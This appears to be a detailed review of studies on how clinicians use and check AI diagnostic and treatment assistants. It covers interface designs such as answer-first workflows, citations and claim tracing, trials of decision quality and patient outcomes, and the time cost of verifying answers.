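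Seventy US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, worked through up to six written cases in an hour. In one group, the AI gave its diagnoses and next steps before the physician answered. In the other, the physician first answered using conventional resources, then pasted the case and her answer into the system and kept or revised her answer. The system could produce a table that combined both sets of diagnoses, with the source of each and the evidence for and against it.

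Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when the AI gave a second opinion and 85% when it gave its opinion first. The difference between the two AI groups was not significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. The AI-first group did score significantly higher, by 8.9%, on the final diagnosis and next steps.

These results do not support making the clinician answer first, but they also provide little evidence about errors. The AI alone averaged 87%, so physicians had relatively few bad suggestions to resist, and a workflow that led them to agree with the AI more often would tend to raise their scores. The scores also combine cases in which the AI was right with cases in which it was wrong. After a second opinion, physicians' scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. One participant noticed that the AI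 had described a patient as having a fever when the recorded temperature was only 99.6 °F, but the trial did not measure how often others overlooked such mistakes.

An earlier trial used the same cases with ordinary GPT-4 and found no significant benefit, so Everett and colleagues credit the improvement to the collaborative design. However, experience may explain part of the difference, since 32% of the participants in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in this one.

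The trial also found that a physician's answer can influence an AI's second opinion, even though the researchers had instructed the model to analyse each case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had answered first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A doctor may take this agreement as confirmation when the model is partly repeating her own view. Software could prevent this by withholding her answer until the model has produced its own, which would be more dependable than instructing the model to ignore it.

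Xu and colleagues also compared participants who answered before seeing the AI's diagnosis with those who saw it first. Both ended up equally accurate, but more participants in the AI-first groups were "deferential", meaning they gave no right answers on images the AI got wrong. Among physicians who saw written explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's diagnosis first. The researchers therefore recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

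The label "deferential" is misleading. Each physician saw only two or three images that the AI got wrong. A physician with the average unaided accuracy of 11.5% who ignored the AI completely would have missed all of them about three-quarters of the time (0.885² is 78% and 0.885³ is 69%). The share labeled deferential therefore greatly overstates how many physicians deferred to the AI. This does not explain the 19-point difference between the two orders, because it applies to both.

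Asking doctors to answer before they see the AI's advice is still reasonable, because it preserves a record of what they thought before the AI could influence them. But late advice may also help less when it is right. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on older diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy if they came before doctors had formed a hypothesis, but made little difference afterwards. Answering first also assumes that the clinician has an answer, and a surgeon who asks about an unfamiliar thyroid drug may only be able to guess.

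### Forced checks before acceptance

Designers can also make users think before accepting the advice. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing functions. Doctors used them before AI, in forms such as checklists, "diagnostic time-outs", and rules that a doctor must name an alternative before settling on a diagnosis.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes early experiments in which requiring people to consider why an AI suggestion might be wrong reduced their reliance on bad advice more than ordinary explanations did. But people often found the most effective checks frustrating or cumbersome. The paper itself tested such checks, called cognitive forcing functions, in AI-assisted writing, not in clinical work.

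Later evidence is mixed. *Who Does What?* (2026), a paper on the roles people give language models in decisions, cites findings that forced checks can make automation bias worse in some settings. It also mentions alert fatigue, in which physicians see so many warnings that they stop reading them. A doctor who must tick "I have reviewed the source" forty times a day may soon do so without looking.

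Chanda and colleagues required physicians in their dermatology study to check every cited passage by rating it. Because all the physicians had to do this, the study can't show whether the requirement helped.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports the closest thing to a recent clinical test, a randomised trial in which 72 physicians with training in AI worked on six written cases. According to the trial's registry entry, the nudge combined information about the model's general accuracy with a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. Physicians could still accept any recommendation without doing anything further.

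The nudge improved the physicians' scores, which is promising but does not by itself show that they got better at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones. If many of the recommendations are wrong, physicians can raise their scores by rejecting more advice. The benefit of such a signal also depends on its accuracy, because a signal that marks a wrong answer as reliable gives physicians another reason to accept it.

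### Citations and claim-by-claim evidence

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) describes an experiment in which people rated a chatbot's answers with relevant citations, random citations or none. Participants trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Of the 197 participants who saw citations, only 83 (42%) opened at least one.

Random citations no longer gave answers an advantage in trust when participants had checked them. These answers got an average trust rating of 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that was not significant. Checking therefore seems to have removed unwarranted trust. But participants who were already doubtful may have been more likely to check, which could partly explain the lower ratings.

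In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), three physicians evaluated answers to 315 cases with images. The study compared OpenAI's o3, which could search the literature and displayed its steps, with the same model without these tools and with GPT-4o. The physicians favoured the reasoning with tools in 84% of cases, most often because it cited literature or guidelines.

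Physicians ranked the answer from the version with tools first of the three in about 95% of cases when it was right and 23.9% when it was wrong. For the version without tools, the figures were about 47% and 27.4%. Part of the apparent improvement in telling right answers from wrong ones comes from the ranking method. Only one answer can come first, so if both versions were right, at least one of them counted as wrongly distrusted. The physicians also compared three answers side by side, whereas a doctor using an assistant normally sees one.

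In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tried to make answers easier to check than they are with whole-answer citations. Their software breaks both the answer and the source papers into individual claims and matches them. It then marks unsupported claims in the answer and lists claims in the papers that the answer leaves out, which could in principle expose omissions.

Twenty-six NASA researchers used PaperTrail for one task and an ordinary interface with links to source passages for another. They had about 20 minutes per task to improve a 300-word AI draft about papers on Mars exploration. The researchers measured reliance on the draft as

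1 − *d* / *n*,

where *d* is the number of word changes between the draft and the edited version, and *n* is the number of words in the longer of the two. A score of 1 means that the participant changed nothing of substance.

| Measure | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance on the draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the edited text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
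| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

PaperTrail lowered trust, but participants edited the draft no more than before. More than half mentioned the lack of time, and one said it made them depend on the AI more. Participants also complained that responses were slow and the screen was cluttered, with nested windows that displayed "only a line or two at a time". They generally liked the idea of tracing claims to their sources, but the display gave them more to read than they could use.

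A longer trial might give users time to learn the interface, but it would need more than the reliance score, which counts changed words and does not measure whether the changes corrected errors. In tests against existing collections of claims, PaperTrail's software found between 62% and 88% of the claims on the reference lists, so a display of omissions would be incomplete.

*A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025) collected medical experts' ratings of explanations set out as arguments. The experts found them reasonably plausible and complete but were reluctant to use them to explain a decision to a colleague, partly because they had no information on how reliable the explanations were. The study did not test whether the arguments exposed errors.

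### Alternatives to the chat window

The chat window may encourage shallow checking. Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (*From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, 2026) observed 12 clinicians as they worked through complex written cases and discussed different interfaces. In the chat window, clinicians tended to scan the answer for one detail that confirmed their view and move on. They did more comparing and criticizing with visual displays of the AI's reasoning, because they could see several factors at once.

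In a different procedure, five of the clinicians also wrote a note to a specialist, as they might when referring a patient, and used it as their prompt. They engaged more deeply with the answer than clinicians who typed whatever question came to mind. Writing the note may have made them set out the case for themselves first, much like committing to an answer.

The clinicians disliked layered windows, which is consistent with the complaints about PaperTrail. They also disliked language about probabilities, which could be a problem for confidence signals like those in the nudge trial. These observations are useful to designers, but the study had only 12 participants and did not count errors, so it does not show that a visual display improves detection.

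Clinicians found voice interfaces disruptive, although they could suit consultations in which the doctor has no time to type. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomised simulation of a voice-based assistant that suggests diagnoses while the doctor talks to a virtual patient. The researchers compared how often physicians submitted a diagnosis that matched a wrong AI suggestion when they could see the suggestion and when they could not. This is a good measure of harm from bad advice because it accounts for physicians sometimes making the same mistake without help. But the study compared having an assistant with having none, so it cannot show whether physicians catch more errors with voice or chat.

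### Designs that have improved discrimination in clinicians

The best evidence that an interface design can help clinicians tell right suggestions from wrong ones comes from the radiology experiment. Radiologists who saw a single diagnosis, with or without step-by-step reasoning, accepted far fewer wrong suggestions than those who saw a ranked list of five, and at least as many right ones. A developer could make this change with little effort, but the finding comes from one experiment with an old model and only a few errors.

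No explanation format has yet clearly helped clinicians reject more wrong advice than an answer alone. Accuracy cues are the most promising addition because they improved physicians' scores in a randomised trial, but a hospital would first need evidence that the cues are reliable for its own assistant and questions. Having clinicians answer before they see the assistant's advice has not improved their final decisions. Claim-by-claim views have not yet been tested by asking clinicians to find known errors.

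## Whether assisted clinicians make better decisions

Doctors who miss many of an assistant's errors may still make better decisions with it than without it, if its right answers help them often enough. Whether they do depends partly on what counts as a better decision. Suppose a patient has a sudden, very severe headache caused by bleeding around the brain. Researchers could judge the doctor in three ways:

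- Agreement with a reference answer: whether she named the bleeding as a likely cause.
- Quality of the plan: whether she ordered the right scan, called the right specialist and avoided harmful drugs.
- Patient outcome: whether the patient survived and recovered.

A diagnosis is easier to score than a treatment plan or a patient's outcome, but a doctor can diagnose correctly and still choose the wrong treatment. Grading the plan covers more of the doctor's work, though the graders have to decide what a good plan contains. Outcomes matter most to patients, but many patients recover whatever their doctor decides, so a trial may need thousands of patients to detect a difference.

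### Agreement with a reference answer

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), the best-known early trial, found almost no benefit from GPT-4. Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without it, and both groups could use conventional resources. Graders scored the physicians' reasoning as well as their diagnoses. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it.

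*Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review from October 2026, reports that physicians with GPT-4 in the trial scored 2 percentage points higher than those without it, after adjustment (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). The trial therefore could not rule out a useful gain or a small loss. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the physicians without it, according to Odabashian in *The Doctors Were Fine. The AI Was Excellent*. The physicians with GPT-4 may have made little use of its advice, but the trial did not establish why they gained so little from it.

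A more recent experiment found a clear gain. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports on 13 family doctors in Spain who held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, based on 40 deliberately difficult cases. An assistant built on GPT-4o listened to every consultation but displayed its suggestions in only some, chosen at random. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. The table gives adjusted percentages.

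| | Without visible AI | With visible AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis among those submitted | 62.3% | 74.6% |
| Right diagnosis listed first | 47.8% | 57.0% |
| Doctor's first diagnosis matched the AI's when the AI was wrong | 38.8% | 55.8% |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant. The last row suggests that seeing wrong suggestions may have led doctors to make mistakes, although they would apparently have made about 70% of those mistakes anyway.

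The doctors had no reference works in either condition, so the 12-point gain is an improvement over working from memory. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

### A hundred and one physicians and GPT-5.4

Clinicians ask assistants about treatment more often than diagnosis, so trials that grade a whole plan are closer to everyday use. An early trial, from 2025, randomly assigned 92 physicians to work on five written cases with or without GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher (confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2), according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center's *Better Together* (2025) reports that 3.7% of the assisted responses could have caused mild to moderate harm, compared with 5.3% of the unassisted ones. The potential for severe harm was nearly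 identical in the two groups.

The randomised study in the NOHARM paper used a much stronger model and harder questions. In April 2026, Wu and colleagues had 101 US physicians write plans for the benchmark's cases. The physicians were all generalists, mostly in internal medicine, family medicine or emergency medicine. Each wrote six plans, two under each of three conditions:

- Conventional resources: internet search and reference works, but no AI tools.
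- AI-assisted: a chat window with GPT-5.4, which had done best in the researchers' tests of models given a prompt for concise, complete advice.
- Any resource: whatever the physician chose, including general chatbots and medical assistants.

This produced 606 plans, 202 for each condition. An AI grader scored them using the same method as the benchmark. Every physician worked under all three conditions, so the result does not depend on one group having better doctors.

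Physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than with conventional resources. The paper describes the gains as modest and shows the average scores in a chart but not in the text.

Many physicians did not use the AI they had access to. They could use AI in 404 cases and sent GPT-5.4 at least one message in 222 of them, though in half of the 404 they could have chosen a different AI product instead. The 222 cases involved 72 physicians. The other 29 never sent GPT-5.4 a message, although by design each of them had two cases in which it was the assigned tool.

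The difference in scores was larger when Wu and colleagues compared plans by whether the physician had used AI. That comparison is weaker evidence because physicians chose when to use it. Those who did may have been more skilled or used it on different kinds of cases. Comparing plans by assigned condition avoids this problem, but it measures the effect of offering an assistant that many physicians will ignore.

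Even the physicians who used GPT-5.4 averaged only 1.8 exchanges with it per case, roughly a question and one follow-up. Longer conversations were not associated with higher scores, though physicians may have written more on difficult cases.

The conversations also contained many good recommendations that never reached the physicians' plans. AI-assisted physicians still scored lower than many AI systems working alone. Wu and colleagues calculated that adding all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to the physicians' plans would have produced higher scores than either the plans or the recommendations alone. The physicians' plans must therefore have included some good ideas that were missing from GPT-5.4's advice. The scoring ignores cost, so the combined plans might be too expensive to carry out in full.

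The study is good evidence that an assistant can improve written plans for difficult outpatient cases. Wu and colleagues did not evaluate citations, so it is unknown whether better displayed evidence would have persuaded the physicians to accept more of the good recommendations. The cases were also mostly of low urgency, and doctors may use an assistant differently when they are responsible for a real patient.

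### Plans scored against guidelines and by specialists

In November 2026, Google and the publisher BMJ reported a larger gain in a study with fewer physicians. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) used software to turn the reference work *BMJ Best Practice* into patient scenarios. Nine primary care physicians first wrote plans for 200 of the scenarios, one physician per scenario, and could use ordinary references. They then saw a recommendation from Gemini 3 Flash, which had searched the web and combined four drafts, and could revise their plans.

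An AI grader counted a plan as adherent if it matched the reference work's recommendation or offered an appropriate alternative.

| Type of scenario | Adherent before AI | Adherent after AI |
|---|---|---|
| Primary care clinic (95) | 61% | 74% |
| Emergency or general hospital care (52) | 52% | 73% |
| Specialist care (53) | 30% | 60% |
| All 200 | 50.5% | 70.0% |

The AI helped most with specialist scenarios, where the physicians had the most room to improve. Ratings rose for 51 plans and fell for six. Most revisions added something, such as a test or a possible diagnosis. Physicians also rejected some bad advice, and one refused to start the thyroid drug levothyroxine before a confirmatory test. Harmful changes were less common. Physicians added an unsuitable test or treatment in 4% of scenarios and dropped a necessary test in 3.5%.

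The size of the gain is uncertain. No group revised its plans without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from reviewing the plans a second time. Google's Gemini models wrote the scenarios, gave the advice and graded the plans, so the grading could favour plans that follow Gemini's style. The researchers had checked the grader against physicians' ratings of AI-written plans, but only one of those plans contained a major error, so the grader's ability to detect dangerous plans written by doctors is largely untested.

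The scoring also rewards thoroughness. A primary care doctor often orders the most useful test first and leaves others for a later visit, whereas a model can list them all without penalty. Bergamaschi and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain may reflect more complete writing rather than better care.

A cardiology trial avoided some of these problems by using real patient records and specialist graders. O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, had nine general cardiologists assess 107 patients with suspected inherited heart muscle disease. Each patient received one assessment from a cardiologist using AMIE, an experimental Google system, and one from a cardiologist without it. Subspecialists then compared the two assessments without knowing which one was made with AMIE.

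The subspecialists preferred the assisted assessment for 46.7% of patients and the unassisted one for 32.7%. They found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of assisted assessments and 24.3% of unassisted ones. Content was missing from 17.8% of assisted assessments and 37.4% of unassisted ones. The cardiologists worked from past records, so the trial shows that their assessments were better with assistance, but not that patients benefited.

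The cardiologists reported that AMIE had missed nothing in 93.5% of cases, yet nearly a fifth of the assisted assessments were missing content. AMIE's advice may have included some of that content and the cardiologist left it out. But the figures are also consistent with the cardiologists overlooking AMIE's omissions, because it is generally hard to notice what an answer leaves out.

### When the grader has examined the patient

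A written plan can improve without the patient receiving better care. A reviewer who reads only the notes cannot tell what the clinician overlooked in the consulting room, and a language model is good at making notes look complete. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* by comparing plans for patients whom a physician had also examined.

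The study took place at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Twenty-one community health workers, who have a three-year diploma, saw 660 patients. They wrote a plan for each patient, received feedback from a language model and revised the plan if they wished. A physician then examined and treated each patient independently, so the AI's advice did not affect their care. Afterwards, the physician rated the health worker's plans from before and after the feedback, without being told which was which.

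The health workers changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients, the diagnoses for 41% and the tests for 33%. They reported that the AI helped them provide better care in 95% of encounters. But the physicians considered 64% of the original plans at least partly inappropriate, and the feedback lowered this share by only 0.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The rate of missing medications fell by 2.5 points from 38.3%, but tests of little clinical use rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients.

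Academic physicians who read the notes later were more favourable. They reviewed plans for 59 patients, chosen because the on-site physician had seen a large potential harm in the original plan or a large change after the feedback. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of plans with each problem for the same patients.

| Problem in the plan | Academic reviewers | On-site physicians |
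|---|---|---|
| Any error | −15.8 | −3.6 |
| Risk of short-term harm | −12.5 | −5.0 |
| Risk of long-term harm | −8.4 | −6.5 |

All three changes were significant for the academic reviewers and none was for the on-site physicians. Much of the disagreement was about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the academics valued the extra treatment more highly. The academics may have known more about the long-term risks, or the on-site physicians may have known better which patients would keep taking the drugs.

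As a check that did not depend on either group's opinion, the researchers ran laboratory tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary tract infection on patients with relevant symptoms. After the AI's feedback, the health workers ordered fewer unnecessary tests for malaria but more for the other two. They did not detect significantly more cases of any of the three conditions.

These results come from health workers seeing patients they would often have referred to a physician, so they may not apply to doctors. But they weaken the evidence from every study that grades only written plans, because Abaluck and colleagues also found improvement when they graded written plans, and most of it did not appear in the ratings by physicians who had met the patients.

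### Patient outcomes in Kenya

The most direct evidence on patients' health comes from the Penda Health clinics, also the site of the earlier safety review. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at the 16 clinics to work with or without a newer version of the assistant. This version was built on GPT-4o. It checked the record automatically during the consultation and displayed a green, yellow or red signal with its advice.

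The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Researchers who did not know which group each patient was in followed up by telephone on days 3 and 14.

Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The result was not statistically significant, because the interval includes 1, which would mean no difference.

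Adjustment reversed the direction of the difference, probably because the two groups' patients were distributed differently across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but only 8.6% of the comparison group's. The adjusted estimate is fairer, but the reversal is a good reason not to treat it as a benefit that narrowly missed significance.

The estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, which was optimistic for an assistant whose advice clinicians could ignore. Given these results, a large benefit is unlikely, but a small one is possible. Seventeen patients without the AI and 14 with it died or went into hospital, and independent reviewers attributed none of these events to the AI. A trial of this size could still have missed rare harms.

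Physicians who reviewed the written records of 2,000 encounters rated the diagnoses, notes and treatment plans more highly in the AI group. But several measures of what the clinicians did were unchanged, including correct use of antibiotics, incorrect prescribing of malaria drugs, and treatment of high blood pressure. Spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15 per patient, while running the model cost $0.04 per patient.

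The AI may have improved the notes more than the care, as the Nigerian results suggest. The clinical officers could copy its suggestions into the record. Also, 14 days is too short to see the benefit of treating a chronic disease, and Penda's clinics already had regular audits and feedback, which left less to improve. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) had linked nearly the same tool to fewer diagnostic and treatment errors in 39,849 visits to these clinics. The randomised trial shows that fewer recorded errors do not easily lead to a measurable difference in health.

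The effect could differ elsewhere. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* notes that the findings need testing in richer countries, where standards of care are already high. A newer model might do better, but only if clinicians acted on its advice.

### Under-use and over-use at the same time

Clinicians can ignore too much good advice and accept too much bad advice in the same trial, and average scores don't show this. Suppose two doctors each get 70 of 100 questions right alone. An assistant has the right answer to 24 of the 30 questions that each doctor gets wrong, but gives wrong advice on some of the others.

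| | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers corrected (of 24) | 9 | 16 |
| Right answers abandoned | 1 | 8 |
| Final score | 78 | 78 |

Both doctors gain eight points. Doctor A's main problem is that she under-uses the assistant, leaving 15 mistakes uncorrected when it could have helped. Doctor B is much more willing to change her mind, but she changes eight right answers to wrong ones. Encouraging both to trust the assistant more would probably help A and harm B.

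Real clinicians show both problems, as the physicians in the CORA study did. The Nigerian health workers received an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient and followed about a third. They followed the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

Clinicians at Penda's clinics did not always follow sound advice, and they adopted some harmful advice. In the trial, a panel examined 1,000 responses that had triggered a red signal and rated 918 of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinical officers followed the advice fully in 195 encounters, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered their decision unjustified in 716 encounters. Only 82 responses were rated lower than "mostly safe", so at least 634 of the unjustified decisions concerned sound advice. In the earlier safety review, Agweyu and colleagues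 found that clinicians had adopted more than half of the harmful recommendations at least in part.

The NOHARM study mainly shows under-use, because physicians left out many good recommendations. Its overall scores do not distinguish between mistakes physicians copied from GPT-5.4 and mistakes they would have made anyway. A modest average gain could therefore come from cautious physicians who used little of the advice, trusting ones who accepted its errors, or both.

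### The AI alone as the standard of comparison

Some results suggest that clinicians may not improve on the assistant's performance. In the NOHARM study, many AI systems working alone outscored the assisted physicians. In the CORA study, physicians would have scored higher if they had copied every answer the assistant gave. In the 2025 GPT-4 trial and in Everett and colleagues' trial, assisted physicians did about as well as the AI alone.

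One could argue that the standard should be the AI alone, because if clinicians are supposed to catch its errors, the two together should do better than the AI does without them. Suppose a doctor scores 70% unaided and 80% with an assistant that would have scored 90% alone. The assistant improved her score, but her review removed more good advice than bad. Comparing her only with an unaided doctor would miss that loss.

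One objection to these studies is that someone had already examined the patient and written down the relevant facts, which is a large part of a clinician's work. When the Nigerian researchers gave their model the symptoms recorded by the physician instead of those recorded by the health worker, its feedback improved. It still closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians', so better notes did not make up for the health workers' lack of training.

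Doctors can also lose points for completeness when they sensibly leave out a marginal test. Bergamaschi and colleagues cite research in which language models recommended more tests and referrals than treating physicians, at higher projected cost, and another study in which physicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective than a conversational AI's. This objection is weaker for the NOHARM study, where physicians received nearly the same instructions to be complete as the models did, but the scoring still did not account for cost.

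Using AI without a doctor is usually not an option. Hospitals are choosing whether to give doctors an assistant, so the relevant comparison is between doctors who have the assistant and doctors who have only their existing resources. Brodeur, who compared a language model with physicians in emergency care, made this argument to Digital Health Insights and called for trials of whether physicians make better decisions with AI than with conventional resources.

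The decision to provide an assistant should therefore rest on how assisted clinicians compare with clinicians using conventional resources. Comparing assisted clinicians with the AI alone is a better test of the claim that clinicians make its advice safer. Average scores so far give that claim little support. However, a clinician who leaves out ten minor recommendations but stops one fatal dose could score below the AI and still be the safer choice, and the published averages do not show how often this happens.

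## Time to answer and the cost of checking

Doctors may want a quick assistant even if it improves their decisions only modestly. How quick it is depends on which time is measured. Response time ends when the software produces its answer, and acceptance time ends when the doctor has read the answer and decided to use it. The time to a checked answer also includes opening the source, comparing it with the answer and, if the answer fails the check, finding another one.

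Companies advertise response times. When OpenEvidence announced a $210 million funding round, it said clinicians could "skip the scavenger hunt, and surface the science in seconds". Its default model, Osler, answers in under five seconds, according to TechTarget. Sackett, which searches more, takes about 30 seconds, and Snow, which writes a report on a complex case, takes five minutes. These figures do not include the time a doctor spends reading.

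Researchers often measure time only until the clinician accepts an answer. *Towards Precision Therapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026) reports that a language model for liver cancer cut the average time to choose a treatment from 59.2 to 27.4 seconds for attending physicians, and from 26.3 to 23.5 seconds for residents. The physicians had already decided each case once without help, so they would probably have been faster the second time anyway. In one case, a physician took 79 seconds to choose to destroy a tumour without surgery, then took 18 seconds to change the plan to surgery with the model's help. The change was correct, but 18 seconds is hardly enough time to check a recommendation against a guideline.

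### Adding up the time

Suppose asking a question and reading the answer takes *a* seconds, and checking it takes *c* seconds. If the doctor has to replace the answer with probability *q*, at a cost of *d* seconds, the average time to a checked answer is

*a* + *c* + *q* × *d*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a manual search takes 240 seconds. The assistant's answer takes 40 seconds to read and 135 seconds to check, and one time in ten the doctor has to do the manual search anyway. The average total is 40 + 135 + 0.1 × 240, or 199 seconds. The assistant therefore saves 41 seconds on average, compared with 200 seconds if only reading time is counted.

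The 135 seconds for checking is a guess, but not an unreasonably high one. Physicians who compared pairs of answers for Feng and colleagues took a median of 127 seconds, even though they were not required to look anything up.

Checking accounts for most of the lost time in this example, so speeding it up would help more than reducing repeated searches. The assistant saves time only if checking takes less than 176 seconds. If it displayed the relevant sentence and checking took 45 seconds, the saving would rise to 131 seconds. If it linked to a 900-word section of a guideline, reading that section at 250 words a minute would take 216 seconds, and the assistant would be slower than the manual search.

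A doctor can also save time by checking fewer answers. If she checks a third of them, roughly as often as the physicians in the CORA study disagreed with their assistant, her average time falls to 93 seconds and the saving rises to 147 seconds. But she gives up the chance to find errors in the other two-thirds, and the formula doesn't account for missed errors because it includes only time.

### Timed comparisons

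The clearest measured time saving comes from the simple task of looking up facts about pacemakers and similar implants. In *Impact of a mobile reference application on the efficiency and accuracy*, Ziacchi, Datteri and colleagues (2026) timed 37 physicians, nurses and technicians at 18 Italian and French hospitals as they did this. A typical question was whether a particular device and its leads were safe in an MRI scanner.

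| Method | Average time per question | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Manuals, PDFs and web search | 264 seconds | 56.8% |
| ChatGPT | 56 seconds | 80.4% |
| iPacemaker, an app with a curated database | 53 seconds | 95.9% |

ChatGPT was much faster than conventional search and more often right. But it worded its wrong answers as confidently as its right ones, so users could find the errors only by checking the manufacturer's documents. If that took as long as a conventional search, the total time would be 320 seconds, and users would have done better to start with the documents. Confirming a stated fact should be quicker than finding it, so the real total is probably lower.

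All participants used the three methods in the same order, with conventional search first and ChatGPT last, so practice may have made the later methods look faster. At least one of the researchers is also affiliated with iPacemaker. Even so, for facts that fit in a table, the curated database was as quick as ChatGPT and left far fewer errors to find.

Randomised trials with harder questions have not found similar time savings. In the early trial of GPT-4 for diagnosis, physicians with the model were not significantly faster than those with conventional resources alone. In the 2025 trial of treatment plans, physicians with the model spent about two minutes longer on each case, although their plans were better. *Impact of Clinical Decision Support Systems on Medical Students' Case-Solving Performance* compared three groups of five or six students working through a case. The ChatGPT group took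 38 minutes, the guidelines group 41 and the online repositories group 45, but the difference was not significant.

Average times can also hide differences in how people use the software. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of AICare, which estimates risks such as death within a year for patients with kidney failure. It displays the risk over time with the factors behind it, and a language model writes a summary. Clinicians assessed five cases with AICare and five without it, and the researchers had usable screen recordings from 12 of the clinicians.

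| Clinicians | Time per case without AICare | Time per case with AICare |
|---|---|---|
| Senior (9) | 114 seconds | 132 seconds |
| Junior (3) | 111 seconds | 75 seconds |
| All 12 | 113 seconds | 118 seconds |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and three juniors are too few to support a conclusion about junior clinicians in general. The recordings suggest that senior clinicians took longer because they spent more time examining the evidence. They inspected points on the risk curve about three and a half times as often as juniors, and compared past trends with current values about four times as often.

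In a separate analysis of eight nephrology clinicians, accuracy with AICare rose from 56% to 80% among seniors and fell from 73% to 60% among juniors. These differences were not significant either, but they are consistent with the concern that clinicians may answer quickly because they have not checked the answer.

Studies of software for detecting brain aneurysms differ on whether it saves time. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers' average time per scan fell from 179 to 136 seconds with AI. Inexperienced readers saved the most time, 64 seconds, but were also misled most by the software's false alarms. In *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection*, median time rose with AI, from 107 to 122 seconds for a junior radiologist and from 89 to 103 for a senior one.

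False alarms from AI software can take up time, because a radiologist has to examine each one before dismissing it. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists about software that looks for bleeding in the brain. In the survey, 34% agreed that the extra time spent on false alarms outweighed the benefits, and 18.5% considered false alarms rare enough to be acceptable.

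Measurements from routine care suggest smaller effects than most of these experiments did. *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries* used hospital software logs to compare how long 17 clinicians spent reviewing records before and after they received AI summaries. The average fell by 18 seconds per visit, from 3 minutes 22 seconds to 3 minutes 4 seconds, but the change was not significant. Eleven clinicians became faster and six became slower.

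### Savings that clinicians report

Clinicians' own estimates are often more favourable. In *DR. INFO at the Point of Care*, Corga da Silva, Romano and colleagues (2026) asked 25 physicians and four medical students in Portugal to use a source-citing assistant on five working days. Each day they rated how strongly they agreed that it had saved them time. The average rating was 4.27 out of 5.

The rating shows that the users liked the assistant, but not how many minutes they saved. The researchers did not measure time, use a comparison group or check whether the answers were right. All of them are affiliated with the company that makes DR. INFO. Diary entries fell from 27 on the first day to 12 on the fifth, and users who found the assistant slow may have been more likely to stop filling in the diary.

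In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), three physicians reviewed 24 AI-written reports on how well patients were following their treatment, with charts beside the text so that they could check each section. Writing such a report by hand usually takes them at least 15 minutes. They changed only about 8.3% of the content, but rated the time saved at an average of 4.79 on a scale where 5 meant no different from writing the report themselves. The three physicians' individual averages were 4.00, 5.00 and 5.38.

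The researchers call this an "accountability paradox", in which a doctor responsible for a report has to check all of it, however good the draft. That is plausible, but the pilot is weak evidence for it. Nobody timed the physicians, and their answers were close to 5 on all 12 questions, including those about quality, so they may simply have stayed near the middle of the scale.

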